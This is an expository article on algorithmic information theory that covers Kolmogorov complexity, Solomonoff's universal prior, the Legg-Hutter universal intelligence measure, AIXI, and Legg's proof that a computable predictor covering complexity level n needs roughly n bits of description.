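# Does high universal intelligence require a long description? Algorithmic information theory and the scaling of AI systems

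## Description length, universal priors and universal intelligence

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Mathematicians developed the idea in the 1960s for strings of symbols, but it applies equally to agents, which are systems that receive observations and choose actions, because a program can produce an agent's behaviour too. The theory therefore lets us ask precisely whether a highly capable general agent must have a long shortest description, or whether a page of code could be enough. A short program can play perfect chess by exhaustive search if it has unlimited time. However, Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves that a program able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must itself be about that complex. Judging how far each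 point applies requires exact definitions of description length, agents and general capability.

### The shortest program for a string

A few words can fully describe a string of a million zeros, as Hutter observes of a million ones in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). If a string instead records a million tosses of a fair coin as binary digits, there is normally no better way to describe it than to read out the digits. The description complexity of a string x, which most authors call its Kolmogorov complexity and write K(x), quantifies this difference. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer print x and halt. That computer, called the reference machine, is a universal Turing machine, an idealised machine with unlimited memory that can run any program.

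A program that prints the zeros needs a loop and the number one million. Writing a number n so that the machine can detect where it ends takes roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, about 29 bits in this case, and the loop adds a fixed amount. A program for the coin tosses can always consist of a print instruction followed by the digits, which takes a million bits, plus about 29 to mark the length and another fixed amount. Hardly any such string has a much shorter program. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million digits, but fewer than 2^999,980 programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than the string. Since each program prints only one string, fewer than one string in a million can have a program that short.

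These programs are prefix programs, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine can therefore detect where a program ends without an end marker. The restriction makes each program a few bits longer, but it also ensures that if every program of length l receives a weight of 2^−l, the weights add up to no more than 1 and can serve as probabilities.

K depends on the reference machine, but only a little. Suppose that someone measures on a different universal machine. Because that machine is universal, some fixed program q makes it simulate the original one. Placing q in front of the original machine's shortest program for x gives a program for x on the new machine, so the new complexity exceeds the old by at most the length of q. The same argument runs in the other direction with another translator. This is the invariance theorem, and the important point in it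 is that the length of q has nothing to do with x. Results in the field accordingly hold "up to an additive constant": they are true except for a fixed number of bits that does not grow with the objects compared. If the translator were 500 bits long, the choice of machine would hardly matter for a string of complexity one million and could matter a great deal for one of complexity ten. (For intelligence scores, the choice of machine has much larger effects than it has for K.)

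Combining programs in a similar way shows that computation adds no information of its own. If a computable rule f turns x into y, then a program for x followed by a program for f produces y, so K(y) is at most K(x) + K(f), up to an additive constant.

No program can compute K in general. Legg (2008) traces this to the halting problem in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. To be sure of K(x), one would have to check every program shorter than the best one found so far, but some of those programs will still be running, and any of them might eventually print x. It is still possible to find an upper bound. Finding a 400-bit program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most 400, and ordinary file compressors provide estimates of this kind.

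### Procedures that never announce a final answer

Problems that no program can solve outright differ in how closely a program can approach them. A function is computable if some program halts on every input with the right value or, for real numbers, with a value as accurate as the user requests. It is limit-computable if some program approaches the right value by continually revising its answer, with no indication of when the answer is final. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which the user can interrupt at any time to take the current answer. That answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows in advance how long that is.

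The halting problem is the simplest example. One can guess that a program runs forever, start it, and change the guess if it stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but this procedure can never certify that "forever" is correct. K works in much the same way. One starts with the program that lists x digit by digit and replaces it each time a shorter program turns out to print x. After finitely many replacements the current program's length equals K(x), but there is no signal that the search is over.

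Leike and Hutter describe limit-computable functions as the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach. Functions beyond that level require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts. The term "incomputable" applies both to K, which a program can approach, and to functions that no program can approach.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

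Ray Solomonoff, working on inductive inference in the 1960s, used program length to say which predictions are reasonable before much data has come in. Let a fair coin supply the bits of a program for the reference machine. The universal prior probability of a string x is the chance that the resulting output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over the programs p whose output begins with x, where |p| is the length of p in bits.

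Each extra bit halves the chance that the coin will produce a given program, so strings with short programs receive most of the probability. Legg gives an example in the programming language C, where one short line prints an endless row of 1s, while a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. Another construction takes a list of hypotheses about the source of the data, weights each hypothesis ν by 2^−K(ν), and averages their predictions. The two constructions agree to within a constant factor. Both express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, without ruling out any hypothesis on the list.

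Strictly, M is only a "semimeasure". Some random programs stop printing after a while, so the prior leaves a positive probability that the observed string is finite, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. The probabilities of "0 comes next" and "1 comes next" can therefore add up to less than one.

If the shortest program for an infinite binary sequence ω has K(ω) bits, a predictor that always chooses the digit to which the prior M gives the higher probability will make at most K(ω) mistakes. Each mistake means that M gave the actual digit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the string observed so far falls by at least half. That probability can never drop below 2^−K(ω), because the shortest program for ω contributes that much by itself, so it can halve at most K(ω) times. For a sequence produced by a 200-bit program, the predictor therefore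 makes at most 200 mistakes, however long it runs. Solomonoff proved a comparable result for random data in 1978: the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities stays below about 0.35 × K(μ), where μ is the true distribution.

This predictor is incomputable. A program can approximate M from below, and the probabilities for the next digit are limit-computable, but no program can compute them to a requested accuracy and then halt. Legg's lower bound applies only to computable predictors, so it does not cover Solomonoff's method.

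### Agents, environments and the score Υ

Unlike a predictor, an agent acts, and its actions may change what happens next. In the standard model, the agent repeatedly sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of everything so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, possibly at random. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the history and the latest action.

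*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the model with a guessing game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is an optimal policy and is right half the time. If they are biased, a policy that keeps count of the results can find a better guess. Chess also fits the model, with moves as actions and a reward for winning.

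The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. A common way to weight distant rewards is to multiply each successive reward by a further discount factor, such as 0.95. But an agent with that factor looks only about 20 steps ahead, and for any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead consider only environments whose rewards never sum to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1 without a discount factor.

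Their measure of universal intelligence, written with the Greek capital upsilon, combines the values from all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ with bounded total reward.

K(μ) is the description complexity of the environment μ. Legg and Hutter define it by numbering all the environments in a fixed list and taking K of the environment's number. They do not use the number itself because a larger number can be simpler than a smaller one. For example, 2^1000 is easy to specify, while a typical 100-digit binary number is far smaller but has no short description. The factor 2^−K(μ) is the universal prior applied to environments. The weights must be unequal because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, and this prior follows Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight.

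Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment might have an intricate structure and still give full reward whatever the agent does. Its weight would be small because its description is long, even though every policy succeeds in it.

To illustrate the weights, suppose there were only three environments, with invented complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. In the simplest, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, pressing the buttons alternately gives a reward. The third is a board game. A specialised policy plays the board game perfectly but does badly in the other two environments. A general policy learns both button tasks fairly well but plays the board game poorly.

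| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Specialised policy: V, and weight × V | General policy: V, and weight × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 3 | 1/8 = 0.1250 | 0.1, giving 0.0125 | 0.8, giving 0.1000 |
| Alternation pays | 5 | 1/32 ≈ 0.0313 | 0.1, giving 0.0031 | 0.6, giving 0.0188 |
| Board game | 10 | 1/1024 ≈ 0.0010 | 1.0, giving 0.0010 | 0.2, giving 0.0002 |
| Υ | | | 0.0166 | 0.1189 |

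The general policy scores about seven times as high. Mastering the board game would add less than 0.0008 to its total, while raising its value in the simplest environment from 0.80 to 0.81 would add 0.00125. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in nearly all the simple ones. The opening question remains unsettled, because a policy can neglect any single complicated environment with almost no reduction in Υ.

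Υ sums over infinitely many environments and contains K, so it is also incomputable. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition of intelligence that practical tests would approximate.

### AIXI, the policy with the highest score

An agent that knew from the start which environment μ it was in could in principle find the best policy by examining every possible future, choosing the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over the environment's possible responses. The reward available to this policy is the informed optimum. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent for unknown environments. AIXI does the same search but replaces the true μ with a mixture of all environments on the list, each weighted by 2^−K(μ). As the history grows, environments that fit it badly lose influence.

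AIXI is the policy π that maximises Υ(π), because a weighted sum of a policy's values in separate environments equals its value in the weighted mixture. Leike and Hutter (2015) make this explicit in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their setting differs slightly from the 2007 definition in using explicit discounting and a wider class of environments that includes semimeasures. AIXI's top score is not independent evidence of its intelligence, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect the equations for AIXI.

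Even AIXI cannot do as well in every environment as an agent that knows which environment it is in. Legg describes an environment with two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none, and a second environment with the doors switched. An agent that knows which of the two it is in can always choose the right door, but no single policy is guaranteed to choose correctly in both, and the agent cannot reverse its choice after learning the result.

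AIXI is also further from being computable than Solomonoff's predictor. Leike and Hutter proved that its standard form is not limit-computable. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and it is hard to establish that they do, even though either action would be fine. The other is that the usual definition of value over an infinite future conditions on the agent surviving forever. They obtained a limit-computable version by changing the definition of value and requiring the agent only to come within a small margin ε of the best value. This improves the theory, but still nobody could run the agent, because there is no way to tell when its choice of action has settled.

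AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ, can be defined in one line, but no program can implement it. By convention, K is infinite for an object that no program computes, so AIXI has infinite description complexity. The question about a page of code therefore has to concern computable agents.

### The description complexity of an agent

For a computable policy π, the description complexity K(π) is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function from histories to actions. Legg defines the complexity of a predictor similarly, as the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions on every input. Only input-output behaviour matters, but over all possible histories, including those that never occur. K(π) is distinct from the K(μ) in the formula for Υ. The formula does not penalise or reward the length of the agent's own program, so any connection between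 a high Υ and a high K(π) needs a proof.

Source-code length gives only an upper bound on K(π), because programmers write comments, repeat routines and type out tables that a formula could regenerate. Counting a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour, also gives only an upper bound. A billion parameters of 16 bits each take 16 billion bits to list, and a program containing that list and the instructions for using it reproduces the network. But if a short random-number routine with a known seed had generated all the parameters, a much shorter program could reproduce the same network.

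K(π) does not depend on memory or running time. A short program can fill any amount of memory with intermediate results. It can also take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, as an exhaustive search of the chess game tree would. Legg allows his predictors unlimited time, storage and data, so his lower bound does not depend on a shortage of any of them.

Whether K(π) counts what an agent has learned depends on when the agent's history begins. Imagine a program that begins with no knowledge and then reads a library. It receives the library's contents through its history, so K(π) covers only its learning rule. Suppose an engineer then copies the program's state and releases the copy as a new agent with an empty history. Whatever the copy retains from the library is part of its behaviour from the first step, so its shortest description must contain that material or some means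 of regenerating it.

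## Why a general predictor must be about as complex as what it predicts

Legg proved his 2006 theorem for predicting a sequence of digits, which is easier than acting in an environment because guesses don't affect later digits. For any given predictor, one can construct a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong, and the rest of the proof takes only a few lines. A second argument shows that the resulting bound is nearly exact.

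### The setting

A sequence here is an infinite string of 0s and 1s. It is computable if some program prints it digit by digit, and its complexity K(ω) is the length of the shortest such program. A predictor is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s, halts, and returns one digit as its guess at the next. It must halt on every finite string, including those it will never be given. Legg places no other limit on the predictor's time, memory or data.

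A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are correct. That point can come after a billion errors, and there may be no way to tell that the predictor has reached it. But a predictor that keeps making one error in every million digits has not learned the sequence.

A predictor covers level n if it learns every sequence of complexity at most n. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 strings of n bits or fewer, so fewer than 2^1001 sequences have complexity at most 1000. How long must a program be to learn them all?

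### How far a short predictor can reach

Every computable sequence ω has a predictor that is at most about as complex as ω itself. Suppose q is the shortest program that prints ω. A predictor p can count the digits it has received, run q until q has printed one more digit than that, and return the last digit printed. It ignores the values of the digits it receives and never makes an error. Apart from q, it contains only some fixed instructions, so K(p) is at most K(ω), up to an additive constant.

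A predictor can also be far simpler than the sequence it learns to predict. Take 2,000 coin tosses followed by 0s forever. A program that outputs this sequence must encode the tosses, so the sequence's complexity is normally close to 2,000 bits. But a short program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the first 2,000 digits.

In his thesis, Legg added a case to answer the objection that all the complexity in this example lies in a brief opening stretch. In the new case, a block of 1,000 coin tosses repeats forever. No matter where reading starts, the rest of the sequence contains the whole block, so its complexity never falls far below 1,000 bits. Yet a short program can learn to predict it. The program goes through pairs of numbers (a, b) in a fixed order, checks whether the digits so far consist of an opening stretch of length a followed by repetitions of a block of length b, and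 predicts from the first pair that fits. Every wrong pair eventually fails to fit the data, so the program settles on a correct one. It can learn any sequence that ends in a repeating block, however long the block, because it gets the block from the data instead of storing it in its code.

The same method works for any family of sequences if a program can list programs that generate them and every listed program prints forever. The predictor follows the first listed program that agrees with the data and moves down the list when that program makes a wrong prediction. Legg mentions that this method can cover the primitive recursive sequences, which a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. One example is the sequence with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 elsewhere. A predictor of fixed length learns all the primitive recursive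 sequences, although their complexities have no upper limit.

No program can list all the computable sequences. *Learning Recursive Functions*, a survey by Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), gives the standard proof, which runs as follows for binary sequences. Suppose a program did list them. Take the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and change each one. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the list and make the changes, but it differs from the kth listed sequence at position k, so it is not on the list. Any computable list must therefore leave out some computable sequence or include programs that eventually stop printing.

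### The diagonal sequence

A similar construction can be applied directly to a predictor p to build a sequence on which its every guess is wrong. The first digit is the opposite of p's guess when run on the empty string, and each later digit is the opposite of p's guess when run on all the digits before it. This infinite sequence is the diagonal sequence of p.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the previous digit. Its first guess is 0, so the diagonal sequence begins with 1. The predictor next guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. It then guesses 0, so the third digit is 1. The resulting sequence is 101010..., a simple alternation.

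The obvious repair is to make the predictor recognise alternation as well. Let the new version continue a repetition when the last two digits are equal and an alternation when they differ. In both cases this amounts to copying the digit from two places back. With only one digit to go on, it repeats that digit, and its first guess is still 0. It now learns 000..., 111... and 101010..., but it has a diagonal sequence of its own:

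| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1001 | 0 | 1 |
| 10011 | 1 | 0 |

From here the pattern continues as 1001 1001 1001..., with each digit the opposite of the one two places earlier. The program that searches for repeating blocks would learn this sequence too. It learns every sequence that ends in a repeating block, so its own diagonal sequence cannot end in one.

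Even a predictor that changes its approach after repeated errors has a diagonal sequence, one on which its every guess is wrong. Suppose we add an instruction to the first predictor, which repeats the last digit, to make the opposite guess from then on if its first 100 guesses were all wrong. This version learns 101010... after 100 errors. Its own diagonal sequence begins with the same 100 digits, which end in 0. The revised predictor then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0, and the same happens at every later step. The resulting sequence is fifty copies of 10 followed by 0s forever, which the original predictor would have learned. The construction works however elaborate p's method of learning from its errors is, because that method is part of p and the construction runs the whole of p at every step.

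The diagonal sequence is also about as simple as the predictor. To print it, a program needs a copy of the shortest program for p, together with instructions to run that copy on the digits so far, reverse its answer, print the result and repeat. These instructions are the same for every p. If they take c bits, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

The construction depends on p halting on every string. If p ran forever on some string, the program that prints the diagonal sequence could get stuck there and print only finitely many terms.

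### The lower bound

Let p be any predictor that covers level n, and let ω be its diagonal sequence. Since p does not learn ω, and p learns every sequence of complexity at most n, the complexity of ω must be greater than n. But it is at most K(p) + c. Combining the two gives Legg's theorem:

K(p) ≥ n − c.

A 5,000-bit predictor must fail on some sequence of complexity at most 5,000 + c bits, where c is the length of the instructions for building diagonal sequences. The value of c depends on the reference machine but not on the complexity level n. If c were 300 bits, no predictor shorter than 700 bits could predict every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits, however long it ran and however much data it received. For levels below 300 bits, the bound would be negative and so would rule out no predictors.

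The theorem applies only to a predictor that learns every sequence below a given complexity. It doesn't rule out a short program that learns most of the sequences with complexity below 1,000 bits, or all the ones that anyone has a use for. The proof identifies only one sequence that p misses, and the program that generates it contains a copy of p. An opponent with access to the predictor's code could produce this sequence deliberately, but there is no general reason to expect it in weather records or English text.

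The method from two sections earlier gives another predictor, of roughly the same length as p, that gets that sequence right from the first digit. The difficulty is learning every sequence in the class with one program. A long program is also not necessarily a good predictor. A program that stored a million coin tosses and used them as guesses would be very complex and almost entirely useless.

### Random guesses

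The diagonal construction also works against a predictor p that tosses coins, even though its guesses can't be known in advance. Legg simulates p closely enough to estimate the probability of each guess, then prints the less likely digit. If p guesses 1 with probability 0.7 after some string, the next digit is 0, and p has a 30% chance of being right. The estimate may pick the wrong digit when the two probabilities are almost equal, so p's chance of success at any step can exceed one half, but only by a negligible amount. The program that prints this sequence contains p and a fixed estimating routine, so the relation between the complexity of the sequence and that of p is unchanged.

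Predictors that state probabilities instead of guessing do no better. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, measures their failure by logarithmic loss, the −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the digit that occurred. The loss is almost zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a probability of one half. If p gives each digit that occurs a probability of at most one half, it loses at least one bit per digit. Over a million digits it loses at least a million bits, while a predictor built for that sequence loses none.

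### A predictor that nearly meets the bound

Legg shows that a program of about n bits is enough to cover level n, so the lower bound is nearly tight. The predictor can't simply run every program of at most n bits, discard those whose output disagrees with the data, and predict from one of the rest, because some of these programs print a few digits and then compute forever without printing another. A predictor has to halt, so it can't wait for all of them, and it has no general way to tell a slow program from one that will never print again.

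The solution is to store the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After seeing k digits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. This always happens eventually, because each of the h programs that print forever will reach k + 1 digits. The predictor then finds one of these h outputs whose first k digits match the data and returns that output's next digit. If several match, it uses the first in a fixed order, and if none match, it returns a fixed digit.

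Suppose there were only four programs. A prints 0000..., B prints 010101..., C prints 0100 and then stalls, and D never prints anything. Here h is 2. The data come from B, and the predictor has seen 010. It waits until two programs have printed four digits. If A and C are the fastest, only C's output fits the data, so the predictor wrongly guesses 0. For its next guess it needs two outputs of five digits. C never prints a fifth, so the predictor must wait for A and B, however long B takes, and every later guess is correct.

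The method fails if h is wrong. If h were set to 3 instead of 2, the predictor would at some point wait forever for a third program, so it would no longer be a predictor. If h were set to 1, it might stop each time as soon as A was ready and never consult B.

The same argument works in general. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each one that stalls prints only finitely many digits. Once k exceeds the length of the longest output from a program that stalls, the h programs that qualify are exactly the ones that print forever. Any two different sequences printed by these programs first differ at some position. Once the data extend past all these positions, every output that still fits the data is the true sequence, so the predictor makes no more errors.

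Storing h is cheap. It is less than 2^(n+1), so n + 1 binary digits are enough to write it, and about 2 log₂(n + 1) further bits mark where the number ends. (If one pads h with leading zeros to exactly n + 1 digits, its length also gives the program the value of n.) With c′ bits for the fixed instructions, this makes

K(p) ≤ n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c′.

For n = 1000, the shortest predictor that covers the level is therefore between 1000 − c and about 1021 + c′ bits long. For n = 1,000,000, the upper bound is about 1,000,041 + c′ bits, so the gap between the bounds is tiny relative to n.

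The predictor stores the count h instead of a table marking each program of at most 1,000 bits as endless or stalling. Such a table would need one bit per program, or about 2^1001 bits in all. With the count, the predictor can find out which programs are endless by running them until enough have qualified. The earlier method for a single sequence of complexity 1,000 already needs a program of about 1,000 bits, and extending it to the entire level takes some 21 more bits, apart from the constants. The length of a general predictor thus grows with the complexity of the hardest sequences it has to learn, and hardly at all with their number. No amount of data from the sequence itself can replace the information h provides about which programs keep running.

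### Predictors that need not halt or answer

Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable sequence despite the lower bound, because it is incomputable. Sterkenburg describes two conflicting requirements, that a predictor should converge on every computable pattern and that it should be computable. The diagonal sequence shows that no predictor can meet both, and Solomonoff's meets only the first.

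A program can approach Solomonoff's probabilities by repeated revision, but Sterkenburg points out that the user still has to decide in each round when to stop revising and make a prediction. If a computable rule decides this, the approximation and the rule together form an ordinary computable predictor, and some computable sequence defeats it. If no computable rule does, nobody can carry out the method. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that no computable approximation shares the long-run behaviour of Solomonoff's priors. By Legg's theorem, if the approximation and its stopping rule take 5,000 bits of code, they fail on some sequence that can be described in at most 5,000 + c bits. The ideal method would make at most about that many errors on the same sequence.

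No program can even produce estimates of Solomonoff's predictions that only ever rise towards the true value. Suppose one could do this for the probability of a 1. We could then feed the predictor 1s until some estimate exceeded one half, which must happen because 111... is computable and the predictor learns it. We could then insert a 0 and repeat the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts the assumption that it learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg uses this argument to show that the predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates converge to the true value but a later estimate may be further from it than an earlier one.

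Another way out is to let the predictor abstain. Vovk and Pavlovic (2018), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, build predictions from "laws of nature", each a set of forbidden observations that a program can list. A user who accepts up to N errors follows the first N laws of a system. If these laws forbid one of the two possible digits, the user predicts the other, and if they forbid neither, the user makes no prediction. Each error permanently breaks at least one of the N laws, so the user makes at most N errors. A universal system does exist in this setting. It forbids everything that any other system forbids, provided that the user accepts some constant multiple of the number of errors allowed under the other system.

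The diagonal construction does not work against such a system, because there may be no guess to reverse. The drawback is that a program can confirm that something is forbidden but may never be able to confirm that it is allowed, so a user who has seen no prohibition does not know whether one will appear later. Vovk and Pavlovic note that they could not construct universal systems in any non-trivial case if they required their laws to be computable in the stricter sense.

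### Putnam's argument and Legg's addition

The impossibility of a universal computable predictor was known long before Legg's paper. In 1963, Hilary Putnam published a diagonal argument against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who sought a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam required the formula to eventually give more than even odds to the next instance of any true computable pattern. He also required it to be computable in a limited sense, so that one could work out how many more confirming cases would raise the odds that far. He proved that no formula of Carnap's kind can meet both requirements, and presented this as an argument against the possibility of a "cleverest possible" learning machine.

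Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) also covers the dispute that followed. One of Putnam's examples was a law under which exactly the prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish this law, and that any adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to do the same. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, so an inductive method need not be able to find it. Putnam's position is stronger for this example, since a short program can learn the prime-number pattern along with every other primitive recursive one. Carnap's reply has more force against diagonal sequences, which are much stranger. A similar disagreement could arise over Legg's requirement to learn every sequence up to level n.

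Putnam believed that ordinary scientific practice escaped his own argument. A scientist can accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data, and will then settle on the true one if anybody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg, drawing on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues in 1994, objects that this relies on a supply of hypotheses from outside the method. No program can generate every computable hypothesis and nothing else, for the same reason that no program can list the computable sequences. If we count the supply as part of the method, the method is no longer computable, and if we allow it as outside help, we must allow Carnap's formulas the same help. The objection seems right, and Legg's upper bound illustrates it on a finite scale, since his predictor can test all the hypotheses up to level n because somebody has given it h.

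Legg's 2006 definition of learning comes from a model that E. Mark Gold developed in the 1960s. In Gold's model, a learner sees more and more values of a function and proposes a program for it each time, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct program. J. M. Barzdin studied the version that Legg adopted, in which the learner only has to give the next value. According to Zeugmann and Zilles, Gold gave this subject its mathematical basis, and Putnam informally anticipated several of its early results.

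In 1985 the statistician A. P. Dawid observed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences, so that events given a 70% probability, for example, happen noticeably more or less than 70% of the time. He also remarked that a system able to forecast for a whole family of probability distributions must be more complex than one made for a single distribution. In 1998 V. V. V'yugin gave an efficient randomised procedure whose output, with high probability, no computable forecasting system can predict.

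Legg acknowledges in his thesis that the elementary results were well known and claims only their proofs as his own. Dawid had compared the complexity of forecasting systems, but without a precise measure of complexity and without considering how complex the sequences they fail on are. The diagonal argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. Legg counted the bits needed to describe the diagonal sequence, which gave an upper limit on the complexity of the simplest sequence that a given predictor fails on. The predictor that stores h shows that this limit can be lowered by little more than 2 log₂ n bits.

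## Why the missing information is about running time

The predictor that covers level n stores the count h, which takes about n bits, even though it can read as much of the sequence as it needs. Those bits must contain information that cannot be learned from any amount of data. Two further results in Legg's 2006 paper show that the difficulty is knowing how long to wait for the programs that might be generating the data.

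### The shortest predictor that learns a sequence

Legg defines a second measure of a sequence's complexity, K̇. While K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that prints ω, K̇(ω) is the length of the shortest predictor that learns ω. Like K, K̇ depends on the reference machine only up to an additive constant. K̇ exceeds K by at most a constant, because a few fixed instructions turn a program that prints ω into a predictor for ω.

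K̇ can be far smaller than K. For a block of a million coin tosses that repeats forever, K is normally about a million bits, but K̇ is no greater than the length of a short program that searches for repeating blocks. If the block had a billion tosses, K would be about a thousand times larger, but the upper bound on K̇ would not change. Legg remarks in his thesis that nobody appeared to have studied this measure before, although it is a very natural one.

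Comparing K with K̇ shows how much of a sequence's information a predictor can learn by observation and how much it must contain at the start. A predictor can learn nearly all of the million bits in the repeating block by observation. If a sequence's K̇ were almost as large as its K, the predictor would have to contain nearly all of the information at the start.

### A sequence that defeats every short predictor

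Legg's Theorem 6.1 shows that for every n there is a single sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although a program of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, can print it. The lower bound alone shows only that every short predictor fails on some sequence. That sequence might differ from one predictor to another, and each such sequence might have a short predictor of its own.

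The proof combines all the short predictors into one, then constructs a sequence that the combined predictor fails to predict. Some programs shorter than n bits are not predictors, because they run forever on some string. The combined predictor therefore stores how many of the programs shorter than n bits are predictors, much as the earlier predictor stores h. After seeing k digits, it runs all these programs on every string of up to k digits, until the stored number of programs have halted on all the strings. Once k is large enough, only predictors can halt on all of them. The combined predictor then counts the errors that each one would have made so far and copies the guess of the one with the fewest, breaking ties by a fixed order.

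The combined predictor guesses wrong at every step of its diagonal sequence. At each step it copies the short predictor with the fewest errors so far, so each wrong guess adds one error to that predictor's count. Suppose some short predictor made only finitely many errors on the sequence, say 50. The combined predictor would then only copy predictors with at most 50 errors so far. Since there are finitely many short predictors and each copy adds an error, this could not continue forever. Every short predictor must therefore make infinitely many errors on the sequence.

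A list of three predictors shows the process. Predictor A always predicts 0, B always predicts 1, and C repeats the last digit, starting with 0. At first no predictor has made an error, so the combination copies A and predicts 0, which makes the first digit 1. B now has the fewest errors, so the combination copies B and predicts 1, which makes the second digit 0. A and B are then tied on one error each, and the combination goes back to A. The sequence continues as 101010..., with A and B each wrong half the time and C wrong every time. A slightly longer predictor could easily learn this sequence, but in the theorem the list includes every predictor shorter than n bits.

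For n = 1000, both K and K̇ of the resulting sequence lie between about 1000 and 1020 bits, up to additive constants. A predictor for this sequence must contain almost as much information as a program that prints it, and reading more of the sequence does not reduce this requirement.

### Sequences that a program can compute on schedule

Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that any such sequence must be extremely slow to compute. If some program q prints ω and, from some point on, always prints the kth digit within 2^k steps of starting, then a single predictor of fixed length can learn ω and every other sequence that can be computed this quickly.

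After seeing k digits, this predictor runs every program of at most k bits for 2^(k+1) steps. It discards any program that has not printed k + 1 digits by then or whose first k digits disagree with the data. It orders the remaining programs from shortest to longest and returns digit k + 1 of the first one's output. If no program remains, it guesses 1.

Because every run has a time limit, the predictor always halts and doesn't need h. Once k is large enough, the predictor runs q, and q finishes within the time limit. Only finitely many programs come before q in the order. Those that print a wrong digit drop out when the data reach that digit, and those that stall drop out when they have too few digits. After that, any earlier program that still qualifies prints ω itself, so the predictor makes no more errors.

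The limit of 2^k steps covers the repeating blocks, the binary digits of π and the sequence that marks the prime numbers. In his thesis, Legg allows any computable limit that keeps growing, including much higher ones such as 2^(2^k). The predictor must then include instructions for calculating the limit, but a formula like this one takes very few bits.

The predictor is short but too slow to use. After 100 digits, it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps for one guess. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 2 × 10^35 years, and each further digit multiplies the work by four. If the shortest fast program for the sequence has 1,000 bits, the predictor doesn't try it until it has seen 1,000 digits, when one guess takes about 5 × 10^602 steps. K̇ measures only the predictor's length, so it doesn't reflect any of this running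 time.

This predictor also has a diagonal sequence. A short program can print it, but that program has to simulate the predictor's whole search at every digit. This takes on the order of 4^k steps, which exceeds the limit of 2^k. A version of the predictor with the limit 2^(2^k) would learn this sequence but fail on another that takes even longer to compute.

### The length of a sufficient time bound

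A short predictor cannot cover a high level, no matter how fast the chosen bound grows. Legg does not state this result, but it follows in a few lines from Lemma 6.2 and the lower bound.

Let b be a computable function, and let K(b) be the length of the shortest program that calculates it. Suppose b allows enough time for level n. This means that for every sequence of complexity at most n, some program prints the sequence and, from some point on, prints the kth digit within b(k) steps. If we use b as the time limit in the predictor from Lemma 6.2, the predictor learns every sequence up to level n. Its complexity is at most K(b) plus a fixed number of bits for the search instructions. But every predictor that covers level n has complexity at least n − c, so

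K(b) ≥ n − c₁,

where c₁ is c plus the length of the search instructions.

A function can grow very fast and still have a short description. A program of a few lines can calculate a tower of k twos, which already has almost 20,000 digits for k = 5. By the inequality, even this function allows enough time only up to a level slightly above the length of its description. Every program that prints the sequence from Theorem 6.1 exceeds each time bound whose description is more than a constant shorter than n bits, and does so infinitely often.

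About n bits are also enough to describe a sufficient time bound. Given h, a program can run all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed k digits, and return the largest number of steps that any of the h needed. For large enough k, this gives every program of at most n bits that prints forever enough time to print k digits. A predictor can therefore use either the count or the time bound to determine how long to wait before giving up on a program that has stopped printing. It cannot learn how long to wait from the digits alone.

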